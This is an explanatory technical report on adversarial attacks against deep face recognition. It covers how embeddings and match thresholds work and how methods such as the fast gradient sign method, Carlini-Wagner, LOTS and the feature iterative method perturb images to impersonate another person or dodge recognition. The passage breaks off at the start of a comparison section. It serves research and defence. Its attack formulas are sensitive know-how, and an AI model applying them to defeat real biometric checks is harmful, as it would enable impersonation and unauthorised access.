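# Adversarial attacks in feature space and label space, and the vulnerability of biometric recognition

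## How does a biometric system decide that two samples come from the same person?

Biometric systems automatically recognise people from their bodies or behaviour, using traits such as the face, voice, fingerprint or iris. Phones use them to unlock, banks to approve logins, and border agencies to compare travellers with their passports. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* cites an estimate that 131 million Americans use face recognition every day. Most current systems use a deep neural network to turn each sample into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They accept a match when two embeddings are close enough together.

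Neural networks of this kind are known to be vulnerable to slight changes in an image, often too faint for a person to notice, that make the output wrong. Someone who knows the network can compute such a change. When the attacker targets the output label of an ordinary image classifier, this is called an attack in label space. An attacker can instead target the embedding in a biometric system, pushing it towards or away from another person's, which is called an attack in feature space. Most research on these attacks concerns faces, so this section uses face recognition to explain how a biometric system reaches its decision.

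### From photograph to embedding

At an automated border gate, the system compares a live picture of the traveller with the photo in the passport. A detector finds the face in the camera frame and locates landmarks such as the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Alignment software then rotates, scales and crops the picture so that these landmarks fall at roughly the same coordinates in every image, which removes a lot of variation unrelated to identity. Research systems often crop to 112 by 112 pixels.

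The network $f$ takes the aligned image $x$ and outputs the embedding $f(x)$, typically a few hundred numbers. Most systems then divide this vector by its length, so that every embedding lies on a sphere of radius 1 and only its direction matters. Systems commonly compare two embeddings by their cosine distance, $1-\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Straight-line distance puts pairs in the same order, because its square equals $2(1-\cos\theta)$ for unit-length vectors.

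One of the two embeddings usually comes from storage. When a person enrols, the system computes an embedding, or averages several, and keeps the result as that person's template. (At the border gate it can compute one from the passport photo on the spot.) The decision itself is a single comparison. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep, Information-theoretic Framework for Robust Biometric Recognition*, write the rule as

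$$\text{match if } D(f(x_1), f(x_2)) \le T, \quad \text{no match otherwise,}$$

where $D$ is the distance and $T$ the threshold. The rule contains no names and no classes. That is odd at first sight, because developers usually train the network as a classifier.

### Training on some people to recognise others

Zhong and Deng (2020), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, describe the standard recipe. Developers start from a large set of labelled photos. CASIA-WebFace, an early public set, has about 490,000 images of 10,575 celebrities. During training the network has an extra final layer with one output for each of the $C$ identities in the set. This layer holds a weight vector $W_j$ for every identity $j$, and multiplies it with the embedding to get a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

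$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{W_y^\top f(x) + b_y}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{W_j^\top f(x) + b_j}}.$$

Here $y$ is the correct identity and the $b_j$ are constants that the network also learns. Training adjusts all the weights to minimize the average cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(y \mid x)$.

After training, developers discard the final layer and keep the embedding. The final layer can only pick among the 10,575 celebrities in the training data, and the traveller at the gate is almost certainly not one of them. Adding an output for each new customer or passport holder would mean retraining the network every time someone enrolled. With embeddings, enrolment takes one pass through the network. In this setting, which researchers call open-set recognition, the system has to tell apart people who were not in its training data. It works to the extent that the features that separate thousands of celebrities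 also separate other people.

For a distance threshold to work, photos of one person must be close together and photos of different people must be well apart. Plain softmax training is not ideal for this because it only requires the correct class to have the highest score, so photos of one person can spread widely across the sphere as long as they stay on the right side of the boundary.

Margin losses address this by making the training task harder than the real one. ArcFace, which Jiankang Deng and colleagues published in 2019, is probably the best known. It normalises the embedding and the weight vectors, so that each score depends only on the angle $\theta_j$ between the embedding and identity $j$'s weight vector, which acts as a centre for that identity. It then adds a penalty $m$ to the angle for the correct identity:

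$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)} + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}.$$

The constant $s$ scales the scores, and the margin $m$ is often set to 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. Suppose a photo's embedding lies 50 degrees from its own centre and 60 degrees from the nearest other one. Without the margin, the correct score is higher, at 0.64 against 0.50 before scaling. With the margin, the correct score falls to about 0.20, below the other score, so training continues to pull the embedding towards its centre. Of two related losses, SphereFace multiplies the angle instead, and CosFace subtracts a margin from the cosine. Zhong and Deng judged in 2020 that this family of losses seemed the most effective in face recognition.

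Some developers skip the classifier and train on comparisons directly. FaceNet, for example, used a triplet loss, which moves the embeddings of two photos of one person closer together and moves the embedding of somebody else's photo farther away. Either way, the finished system is a function from images to embeddings, plus a threshold.

### Choosing the threshold

Whoever deploys the system has to choose the threshold $T$, which trades off two error rates. The false accept rate (FAR) is the share of different-person comparisons that the system accepts, and the false reject rate is the share of same-person comparisons that it rejects.

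A made-up example shows the trade-off in choosing a threshold. Ten pairs of photos of the same person have distances of 0.18, 0.22, 0.25, 0.29, 0.33, 0.36, 0.41, 0.47, 0.56 and 0.68. Ten pairs of photos of different people have distances of 0.44, 0.52, 0.61, 0.66, 0.71, 0.75, 0.80, 0.86, 0.93 and 1.02. The two groups overlap, so no threshold classifies all twenty pairs correctly.

| Threshold | Same-person pairs rejected | Different-person pairs accepted |
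|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.54 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.70 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

At a threshold of 0.54, both error rates are 20%, which is the equal error rate (EER) of this toy system. Researchers like the EER because it summarizes the trade-off in one number, but few operators would use that threshold. A bank would normally set a very low FAR and accept more false rejections.

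The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main independent tests of face recognition, uses slightly different terms. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), the false match rate and false non-match rate describe single comparisons, while the international standard reserves "false accept" and "false reject" for whole transactions, in which a person may get several attempts. Papers on adversarial attacks tend to use FAR for both the false match rate and the false accept rate. NIST also uses similarity scores instead of distances, so a match in its tests needs a score at or above the threshold. The scale of those scores differs between developers, and they are not probabilities of a match.

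The examples so far concern one-to-one verification, such as checking whether a person is the one in the passport. In one-to-many identification, the system compares a photo with a gallery of templates, such as a watchlist, and returns any that fall within the threshold. This is harder because someone who is not in the gallery must fail to match every entry. One of NIST's test galleries holds 727,975 photos. If a system had a false match rate of one in a million and the comparisons were independent, which they are not quite, about half of all searches for people outside that gallery would produce at least one false match. Large identification systems therefore need much stricter thresholds.

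A single threshold also does not protect everyone equally. For one algorithm in NIST's slides, searches for women born in East Asia produced false matches about 200 times as often as searches for women born in Eastern Europe. Part of that gap arose because the gallery contained more than three times as many East Asian women, and so more chances for an error. Part also depends on how well the algorithm tells members of each group apart. A quoted FAR is an average over the pairs the testers chose, so the rate for a particular group can be higher or lower.

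### How accurate current systems are

NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) uses government photos to test algorithms submitted by developers around the world. Older papers call it FRVT, its name before NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* programme split recognition from other kinds of face analysis. The figures below come from *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a summary of NIST's results as of October 19, 2026, by Neurotechnology, a company that takes part in the tests. The results list one algorithm for each of 451 developers, though not every developer has a result in every scenario.

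| Photos compared | False match rate | Best false non-match rate | Median false non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | 0.001% | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots 12 or more years apart | 0.001% | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 0.0001% | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa and border photos, heads turned 45 degrees or more apart | 0.0001% | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photos | 0.0001% | 0.28% | 4.70% |
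| Border photo and unattended kiosk photo | 0.001% | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The best algorithm for comparing visa and border photos wrongly rejects about one genuine pair in 700, at a threshold where it accepts one pair of strangers in a million. Errors are much more common when the images are poor. Kiosk cameras work without an operator, and many of their images show the face tilted downwards or partly cut off. Even the best algorithm wrongly rejects one genuine pair in 30 on kiosk images. Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*, describes the leaders as converging on the mature benchmarks, with competition moving to difficult images and demographic differences. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, describes those demographic differences as persistent.

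For one-to-many search, ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports a July 2024 miss rate of 0.15% for algorithms from the Japanese company NEC. At the threshold used, one in a thousand searches for someone not in the database produced a false match.

These numbers are remarkable, but they measure ordinary errors. To estimate the false match rate, NIST's testers compare photos of different people of similar age, sex and ethnicity who have not tried to resemble each other. A rate of one in a million therefore measures how rarely the system errs on inputs that arise naturally. An attacker can search for inputs that cause errors, so it does not follow that an attack would take about a million attempts. NIST's introductory slides on biometrics list accuracy and resistance to circumvention as separate desirable traits.

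### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in deep image classifiers in 2013. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020) defines the attacker's task as finding the altered image $x'$ that minimises $\|x'-x\|_2$, its distance from the original image $x$, while changing the model's output and keeping every pixel's brightness valid.

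Many attacks instead fix a limit on the size of the change, called the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, and look for the most damaging change within it. What the budget limits depends on how the attacker measures size. The $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all pixel values, so a budget in this norm limits the total change. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget in this norm limits each value's change separately.

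A face image of 112 by 112 pixels with three colour channels contains 37,632 values, each between 0 and 255. An $L_\infty$ budget of 8 lets an attacker shift each value by up to 8 levels, which is hard to see. If every value shifts by the full 8, the $L_2$ norm of the change is about 1,552. An attacker with an $L_2$ budget of that size could instead change only 37 values from one end of the range to the other, enough to repaint about a dozen pixels. Numbers from papers that use different norms are therefore not directly comparable.

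An attacker finds a damaging change to an image with the same kind of gradient calculation used to train the network. Training computes the gradient of the loss $J$ with respect to the network's weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x J$, which has one entry for each pixel value. Each entry gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. In a label-space attack, $J$ is a loss on the class label. A feature-space attack replaces it with a function of the distance between embeddings.

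For a small change $\delta$, the loss is approximately

$$J(x+\delta) \approx J(x) + \nabla_x J \cdot \delta.$$

If each entry of $\delta$ may be at most $\varepsilon$ in size, the sum on the right is largest when every entry takes the full value $\varepsilon$ with the sign of the matching gradient entry. That gives the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014:

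$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)).$$

This pushes the image away from its correct label $y$. To push it towards a chosen label $y_t$, the attacker computes the loss for $y_t$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Under an $L_2$ budget the best step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length $\varepsilon$. (Xie and colleagues use this scaled version in their training procedure but still call it the gradient sign method, so the name alone does not settle which formula a paper used.)

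The approximation holds only near $x$, and a single large step can overshoot. The iterated form takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{n+1} = \text{clip}\big(x_n + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_n, y))\big), \qquad x_0 = x.$$

The clip operation resets any value that differs from the original image by more than $\varepsilon$ or falls outside the range from 0 to 255. In Zhong and Deng's version, each step changes a value by one brightness level, and the number of steps is the smaller of $\varepsilon+4$ and $1.25\varepsilon$, which is 10 when $\varepsilon$ is 8. The iterated attack succeeds more often than the single-step attack against the model that supplied the gradients.

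### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

In an impersonation attack, the attacker tries to be accepted as a specific other person. Xie and colleagues consider a legitimate user who slightly alters their own image to match a colleague's template and gain that colleague's access rights. In a dodging attack, the attacker tries not to match their own template. For example, a person who was refused a visa might apply again under another name, and would benefit if the search of earlier applicants missed them. This example comes from NIST slides, which discuss it as an ordinary error. Vakhshiteh and colleagues regard dodging as easier than impersonation, since any wrong answer is enough.

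Lowering the distance threshold makes impersonation harder but dodging recognition easier. In the toy example, an impostor who starts at a distance of 0.80 from the victim must close a gap of 0.40 if the threshold is 0.40, but only 0.10 if it is 0.70. Someone who starts at 0.25 from their own template and wants to dodge recognition must move a little over 0.15 farther away if the threshold is 0.40, and a little over 0.45 if it is 0.70.

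Results also depend heavily on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the network's weights, the stored templates, the threshold and any defences, and can compute every gradient exactly. A grey-box attacker has the network but not the templates, which is realistic when a company builds its product on a publicly available model. The missing templates may be only a small obstacle, because the attacker can run another photo of the victim through the network. If the system works well, the resulting embedding will lie close to the stored one.

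A black-box attacker has no access to the network or the templates, and so cannot compute the target system's gradient. Some black-box attackers send the system many altered images and use its responses to guide the attack. Others compute the perturbation on their own surrogate model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target. Zhong and Deng consider the surrogate approach more practical, because a system can detect a long run of queries about the same pair of faces. Most of these experiments assume that the attacker can give the system an image file. At a border gate, the attacker would need a perturbation that still works when captured by a camera, and would often have to pass a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is standing there.

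## How does an attack on features differ from an attack on labels?

Attacks on labels and attacks on features can use the same gradient methods and differ mainly in the loss. In both, the attacker can change the embedding only by changing the image. The term "feature space" refers to where the attacker measures progress.

### Two optimisation problems

Xie and colleagues write the two attacks as a pair of nearly identical problems. The attacker starts from their own image $x_1$ and wants to pass as the different person shown in $x_2$. In label space the model is a classifier that outputs a label $\ell(x)$, and the attacker solves

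$$\min_{x}\ \|x-x_1\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell(x)=\ell(x_2).$$

In feature space the model outputs an embedding $f(x)$, and the attacker solves

$$\min_{x}\ \|x-x_1\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(f(x),f(x_2))\le T.$$

So the first problem asks for the smallest change that gives the image the victim's label, and the second for the smallest change that brings the embedding within the match threshold $T$ of the victim's. (Xie and colleagues also average this smallest change over many pairs of images to measure how robust a network is.)

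They present the second problem as a relaxation of the first, because the outputs need only be close, not identical. The first is a special case of the second. If the model's output is a label, and $D$ is 0 for equal labels and 1 for different ones, setting $T=0$ gives the label-space problem.

The two constraints describe regions of very different shapes, though. A classifier assigns the label B wherever B's score is higher than everyone else's. That region extends from B's weight vector to the boundaries with B's neighbours, so its size depends on who else was in the training set, and it shrinks if the developers add someone who looks like B. The match region is a round cap on the sphere, centred on the victim's embedding, and its size depends only on $T$.

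### A worked example

Suppose all embeddings lie on a circle, so a single angle describes each one. Identity A is at 0 degrees and identity B at 80. A classifier trained on both has its boundary halfway, at 40 degrees. The recognition system compares embeddings instead of using the classifier, and it declares a match when two are at most 30 degrees apart, a cosine distance of 0.134. B has two photos, one at 80 degrees and one at 95, and the system may have enrolled either. A perturbs their own photo to impersonate B.

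| Perturbed face | Classifier's label | If B's photo at 80 is enrolled | If B's photo at 95 is enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 degrees | B | 39 apart, rejected | 54 apart, rejected |
| 51 degrees | B | 29 apart, accepted | 44 apart, rejected |
| 78 degrees | B | 2 apart, accepted | 17 apart, accepted |

The face at 41 degrees has just crossed the boundary, so the attack has fully succeeded in label space. An attacker who wants the smallest change has no reason to go further, but the recognition system still rejects the face.

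For an attacker who holds the photo at 80 degrees, the face at 51 degrees solves the feature-space problem. But the attack fails if the system enrolled the other photo, because a face must be at 65 degrees or more to match that one. An attacker who does not know which photo is on file should therefore aim well inside the threshold, as with the face at 78 degrees, which matches both photos.

A face at 31 degrees no longer matches A's own template at 0, so A has dodged recognition even though the classifier still labels the face A. A researcher who looked only for changed labels would count this attack as a failure. The face at 41 degrees matches neither A nor B, so it works for dodging but not for impersonation.

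In general, if two identities are $\Theta$ degrees apart and the threshold is $\tau$ degrees, the label changes after $\Theta/2$ degrees, impersonation needs $\Theta-\tau$, and dodging needs just over $\tau$. When $\tau$ is less than $\Theta/2$, changing the label is not enough to produce a match. In a very lenient system, where $\tau$ is more than $\Theta/2$, the match comes before the label changes. With a threshold of 45 degrees, for example, a face at 36 degrees would match B while still carrying the label A.

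The circle shows only which outcomes count as success under each definition. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and moving one by 10 degrees may take a tiny change to one image and a large change to another.

### Adapting the Carlini-Wagner attack

Neither problem is easy to solve as written. A label stays constant while the image changes and then jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, dealt with this by looking for a smooth substitute: a function $g$ that is zero or negative exactly when the image has the target label $t$. They then minimised a weighted sum of the change and the substitute:

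$$\min_{x}\ \|x-x_1\|_2^2 + c\,g(x), \qquad g(x)=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x)-Z_t(x),\ -\kappa\Big).$$

Here $Z_i$ is the score of class $i$ before the softmax. The penalty $g$ is positive while another class leads. Once the target class leads by $\kappa$, the penalty stops falling and only the size of the change matters. Setting $\kappa=0$ leaves the image at the boundary, and a larger $\kappa$ pushes it further into the target class's region.

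The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. In tests on handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded when $c$ was below 0.1, and that it always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary when $c$ was above 1. They therefore used a binary search to find the smallest value that worked, with 20 rounds of up to 10,000 optimisation steps each.

Carlini and Wagner also compared seven candidates for $g$. The worst was cross-entropy, the loss that earlier researchers had suggested most often, and it needed about three times as much change as the best. The margin above uses the scores before the softmax. With one of the three methods they tried for keeping pixel values valid, the attack reached a randomly chosen target label in 100% of cases using this margin, but in only 44% when they computed the margin from the softmax probabilities. Xie and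 colleagues' restatement of the attack uses softmax scores, so the original paper is the better source for the label-space version.

To move the attack into feature space, Xie and colleagues replace $g$ with the distance between the two embeddings:

$$\min_{x}\ \|x-x_1\|_2 + \lambda\,\big(1-\cos\theta\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $f(x)$ and $f(x_2)$, and $\lambda$ plays the role of $c$. Their printed formula has "cos" in place of $1-\cos\theta$. Read as cosine similarity, it would have the attacker push the two embeddings to opposite sides of the sphere. Their text calls the term the cosine distance, which is clearly what they mean.

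Something does get lost in this adaptation. Carlini and Wagner's penalty stops falling at a definite point, whereas the cosine distance keeps falling until the two embeddings coincide. Where the image ends up therefore depends on $\lambda$. A small value leaves it outside the threshold, and a large one drives it far inside at the cost of a more visible change. A closer counterpart to the original would be

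$$g(x)=\max\big(D(f(x),f(x_2))-T,\ -\kappa\big),$$

which is zero or negative exactly when the system declares a match. With $\kappa=0$ it would produce something like the face at 51 degrees, and with a larger $\kappa$ something like the face at 78.

### Which way each loss pushes

The chain rule makes the difference between the two attacks precise. Write $z=f(x)$ for the embedding and $J_f$ for the matrix of derivatives of each entry of $z$ with respect to each pixel value. For any loss $L$ computed from the embedding,

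$$\nabla_x L = J_f^\top\, \nabla_z L.$$

The matrix $J_f$ is the same in both attacks. They differ only in $\nabla_z L$, the direction in which the attacker tries to push the embedding. For the cross-entropy loss on a target class $t$ and for half the squared distance to a target embedding $z_t$, the gradients are

$$\nabla_z\big(-\log p_t\big)=\sum_j p_j W_j - W_t, \qquad \nabla_z\,\tfrac12\|z-z_t\|_2^2 = z-z_t.$$

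The attacker moves against the gradient. In feature space, this direction points straight towards the victim's embedding. In label space, it points towards the victim's weight vector and away from the average of all the weight vectors, weighted by each identity's current probability.

A face can move away from the other identities without moving towards the victim. If the scores in the circle example are simply the cosines of the angles to A and B, B's lead over A keeps growing past B's own position at 80 degrees and peaks at 130 degrees. Beyond 110 degrees, the classifier labels the face B with very high confidence, but the recognition system does not accept it as B.

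A label-space attack can still produce a match. In this setup, a Carlini-Wagner attack with $\kappa$ between about 0.23 and 1.20 would stop within 30 degrees of B's photo, but the attacker can't determine that range from the label objective. The label gradient also shrinks towards zero once the target class has a probability close to 1, wherever the victim's photo is. This slows methods that use the gradient's size, but not the fast gradient sign family, which uses only its sign.

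### Sabour and colleagues' feature adversaries

The idea of attacking a network's internal representations came from work on ordinary image classifiers. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015) altered a photo so that its internal representation closely resembled that of an unrelated photo. They called such altered images feature adversaries, to distinguish them from the label adversaries of earlier research.

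Their method takes a source image $I_s$, a guide image $I_g$ and a layer $k$ of the network. If $\phi_k(I)$ is the output of that layer for image $I$, the altered image is

$$I_\alpha = \arg\min_I\ \|\phi_k(I)-\phi_k(I_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|I-I_s\|_\infty < \delta.$$

They usually set $\delta$ to 10 brightness levels out of 255, which left little visible distortion and no trace of the guide. They solved the problem with L-BFGS-B, a general-purpose optimiser that handles limits on each variable directly. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, adds the condition that the classifier must give the two images different labels. This condition only restricts which pairs the attacker may choose, and the quantity to minimise does not include a label.

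The attack on features also changed the labels, even though it did not target them. Sabour and colleagues took 100 random pairs of photos from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and attacked the last layer before the class scores in a network called Caffenet. This layer outputs 4,096 numbers, which are the closest thing in that network to a face embedding. Caffenet never gave an altered image its source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95% of cases. Other networks gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

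So changing the features nearly always changed the label. To see whether the reverse held, the researchers also made label adversaries with Christian Szegedy's original method and compared the two kinds in Caffenet, where many units output zero for any given image. In the layer just before the class scores, they counted the units that were active for the original image, the altered image or both. Label adversaries kept much more of the original image's pattern of active units, with 39% of those units active for both images, compared with 12% for feature adversaries.

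In 71% of the pairs tested on Caffenet, a feature adversary had exactly the same three nearest neighbours as its guide, so its representation looked like that of an ordinary photo of the guide's class. Label adversaries tended not to be close even to their own nearest neighbour, like the face at 41 degrees, which has B's label but is not near any photo of B.

Feature attacks sometimes failed. On a version of Caffenet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, the optimiser often stopped before the features came close to the guide's, although attacks on the same network's class scores worked easily. Sabour and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning distorted the layer so that distances in it no longer meant much. Developers train face recognition embeddings specifically to make distance meaningful, so this obstacle should be less common in face recognition.

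### LOTS

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, brought the idea to face recognition. Zhong and Deng credit them with the first feature-level attack on deep face models. LOTS stands for layerwise origin-target synthesis. The "origin" is the attacker's image $x_o$, and the target $t$ is a list of numbers that the features at layer $l$ should imitate. The loss is half the squared distance between the two, and its gradient gives the direction of each step:

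$$\eta^{(l)}(x_o,t)=\nabla_{x_o}\left(\tfrac12\,\big\|t-f^{(l)}(x_o)\big\|_2^2\right).$$

Rozsa and colleagues considered L-BFGS too expensive and used a simple loop instead:

1. Compute the gradient $\eta^{(l)}$ at the current image.
2. Divide it by its largest absolute entry, so that no pixel value moves by more than one brightness level.
3. Subtract the result from the image and clip every value to the range from 0 to 255.
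4. Round a copy of the image to whole brightness levels and test the copy. If it is close enough to the target, stop. Otherwise go back to the first step with the unrounded image.

The unrounded image matters because most entries of the scaled gradient are smaller than 1. Suppose a pixel value should fall by 0.3 at every step. If the attacker rounded the working image after each step, the value would never change. Without rounding, it falls by 0.6 over two steps, and the rounded copy shows a change of one level.

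For a recognition system that compares embeddings, "close enough" means within the match threshold. Rozsa and colleagues set their thresholds so that the system wrongly accepted one in a thousand comparisons between different people. For cosine distance, the threshold was 0.1544, an angle of about 32 degrees, so the 30 degrees in the worked example is plausible. LOTS has no perturbation budget, but the researchers stopped any attempt that had not succeeded after 500 steps and counted it as a failure, because in their experience longer runs left highly visible marks.

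The target can be the features of one photo, an average over many photos or any other vector. In the main experiments, it was the victim's template, an average over up to 50 photos. Rozsa and colleagues also used the same loop to attack labels, by applying it to the network's softmax output with a target of 1 for the victim and 0 for everybody else. This let them compare both kinds of attack on one network, and they found that systems that compare embeddings were easier to fool.

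### The feature iterative method

Zhong and Deng (2019), in *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization*, returned to a fixed budget per pixel value. They took Sabour and colleagues' objective, applied it to embeddings scaled to unit length, and solved it with the iterated gradient sign method. In their 2020 paper they named the result the feature iterative method (FIM) and gave it two objectives. For impersonation, the two photos show different people and the attacker solves

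$$\min_{\Delta x}\ \big\|F(x_s+\Delta x)-F(x_t)\big\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\Delta x\|_\infty<\varepsilon,$$

where $F$ is the unit-length embedding, $x_s$ the attacker's photo and $x_t$ the victim's. For dodging, the two photos show the same person and the attacker maximises the distance under the same limit:

$$\max_{\Delta x}\ \big\|F(x_s+\Delta x)-F(x_t)\big\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\Delta x\|_\infty<\varepsilon.$$

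Both lead to one update rule, with a minus sign for impersonation and a plus sign for dodging:

$$x_{n+1}=\text{clip}\Big(x_n \mp \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_n}\|F(x_n)-F(x_t)\|_2\big)\Big), \qquad x_0=x_s.$$

FIM uses the same clipping, step of one brightness level and number of steps as the label-space version. The later paper *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2022) accordingly presents it as the standard iterated attack with an embedding loss in place of the label loss.

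The impersonation update in both of Zhong and Deng's papers mistakenly adds the sign of the distance gradient, which would push the two embeddings apart. The step-by-step algorithms in their 2020 paper have the correct sign.

Some differences between published feature attacks have no effect on the result. Zhong and Deng minimised the squared distance in 2019 and the plain distance in 2020, but the two gradients differ only by a positive factor. The sign function removes this factor, so every step is identical. The same is true of cosine distance when the embeddings have unit length.

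For dodging, the attacker needs a second photo of themselves to move away from. If $x_t$ were the same image as $x_s$, the distance would start at zero, its minimum, and the gradient would give no direction in which to increase it.

The meaning of dodging also varies between papers. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* defines it as making the model recognise the attacker as somebody else. That definition fits a classifier, which always assigns the photo to someone. In one-to-one verification, the attacker only needs the system to find no match, and FIM's dodging objective does not require the altered photo's embedding to resemble any particular person's.

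A more important difference is what the attacker holds fixed. Xie and colleagues fix the required distance and look for the smallest change to the image, while Zhong and Deng fix the largest allowed change and look for the smallest distance. The first approach gives a perturbation size for each pair of faces, and the second gives the share of pairs that end up within the threshold. FIM also continues after the embedding crosses the threshold, until it has used all its steps. With a large enough budget, it would tend to produce the face at 78 degrees in the worked example, while the solution to the smallest-change problem is near 50.

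### Other attacks with the same name

Researchers also use "feature-space attack" for methods with quite different goals. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, perturb the features themselves and then turn them back into a picture. An encoder, made from the first few layers of a trained network, converts the image into grids of numbers called channels. The attacker changes the mean and the spread of each channel but keeps the pattern within it. In research on image style, these two statistics capture things like vivid colours or sharp outlines. A second network, the decoder, then produces an image with the altered style. Formally, the attacker looks for a change $a$ to the features that solves

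$$\max_{a}\ L\Big(\text{decoder}\big(a(\text{encoder}(x))\big),\ y\Big),$$

where $L$ is the attacked classifier's loss on the correct label $y$.

The pixel changes can be much larger than in an ordinary attack and still look natural, because they follow the content of the picture. Defences designed for small pixel changes did badly. Xu and colleagues report that one classifier trained to resist such changes fell to 1.25% accuracy on ImageNet. But the attacker still aims for a wrong label, so in the terms used for biometric systems this is a label-space attack with an unusual rule about which changes the attacker may make. Xu and colleagues' definition even includes ordinary pixel attacks, since the encoder and decoder may both leave their input unchanged.

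*Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to the biometric meaning. Its Activation Attack minimises the distance between a source image's features and a target image's features at a chosen layer, much as Sabour and colleagues did, but with iterated sign steps. To choose the target image, the attacker picks a class at random, then searches a small library of images from that class for the one whose features lie furthest from the source's. The attack aims to make a hidden classifier output the target's label, and it did so more often than the label-based attacks in the paper's comparison.

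An attack on one network's features works against another network's labels only if changing the features is enough to change the label, and if the two networks have learned similar features with class boundaries in similar places. Inkawhich and colleagues state these assumptions, and they also have to find the best layer to attack by experiment. A face recognition system compares embeddings, so these assumptions do not matter and the embedding is the obvious layer to attack.

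### What the attacker needs to know about the target

A label-space attack can impersonate someone only if the network has an output for that person. This is a serious restriction in biometrics, where the people enrolled in a system are rarely in the network's training data. Rozsa and colleagues could target only the 2,622 celebrities on whom their network was trained. The attacker does not need an output, and six of their twelve attackers were celebrities from outside the training set.

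Researchers have found two ways around the missing class. Zhong and Deng passed each photo through the network and used the training identity it output, a celebrity, as a stand-in label. The attacker then pushes the image towards that celebrity, hoping that this also brings it closer to the victim. The stand-in can be a poor match because none of the thousands of training identities is the victim.

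The alternative is to add the missing class to the network. In *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019) did this to compare attacks on a face network for 500 people in a test set. They replaced the network's final layer with a new one that had 500 outputs, and trained it on the test set's photos, which averaged about 340 per person. An attacker could do the same for a chosen victim, but would need a collection of labelled photos and some extra training. The attack would also target a layer that the real recognition system does not contain.

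A feature-space attack needs only a target vector, which the attacker can compute from a photo of the victim. The main methods compare as follows.

| Attack | What the attacker needs for the target | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | A class in the classifier | As small as possible |
| Sabour and colleagues | One guide image | Fixed, usually 10 levels per value |
| Rozsa and colleagues | One photo, a template or any vector | None, but at most 500 steps |
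| Xie and colleagues, in feature space | One photo | As small as possible |
| Zhong and Deng | One photo | Fixed, 10 levels per value in their 2020 tests |

All five methods also require gradients, so the attacker must have the network or a surrogate for it. Knowing the threshold $T$ is less important. LOTS uses it as a stopping criterion and the smallest-change problem uses it as a constraint, but FIM does not use it during the attack. An attacker who does not know $T$ can get as close to the victim's photo as the budget allows.

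Rozsa and colleagues suggest that an attacker could approximate a stored template by downloading several photos of the victim and averaging their embeddings. In the worked example, averaging the photos at 80 and 95 degrees gives a target of 87.5 degrees. A face that stopped 20 degrees short of that target, at 67.5, would match either photo, while a face that stopped 20 degrees short of the photo at 80 would match only that one.

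## Which kind of attack works better against the same face recognition system?

Three research teams have compared feature-space and label-space attacks directly. The feature-space attack impersonated people far more often in two of the comparisons, and the two attacks performed almost equally well in the third. Much of the difference depends on when each attack stops, which researchers often decide separately from the attack's objective. The comparisons are also fairly old, as the first dates from 2016 and the newest network in any of them dates from 2020.

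### One network, three recognition systems

Rozsa and colleagues tested LOTS, their method for imitating a chosen set of features, on three systems built from VGG Face, a network trained to classify photos of 2,622 celebrities. One system used the network as a classifier. The other two compared its embeddings with stored templates, one by Euclidean (straight-line) distance and the other by cosine distance. All three covered the same 2,622 people. To set the thresholds, the researchers made about 341 million comparisons between different people and allowed one false accept in a thousand.

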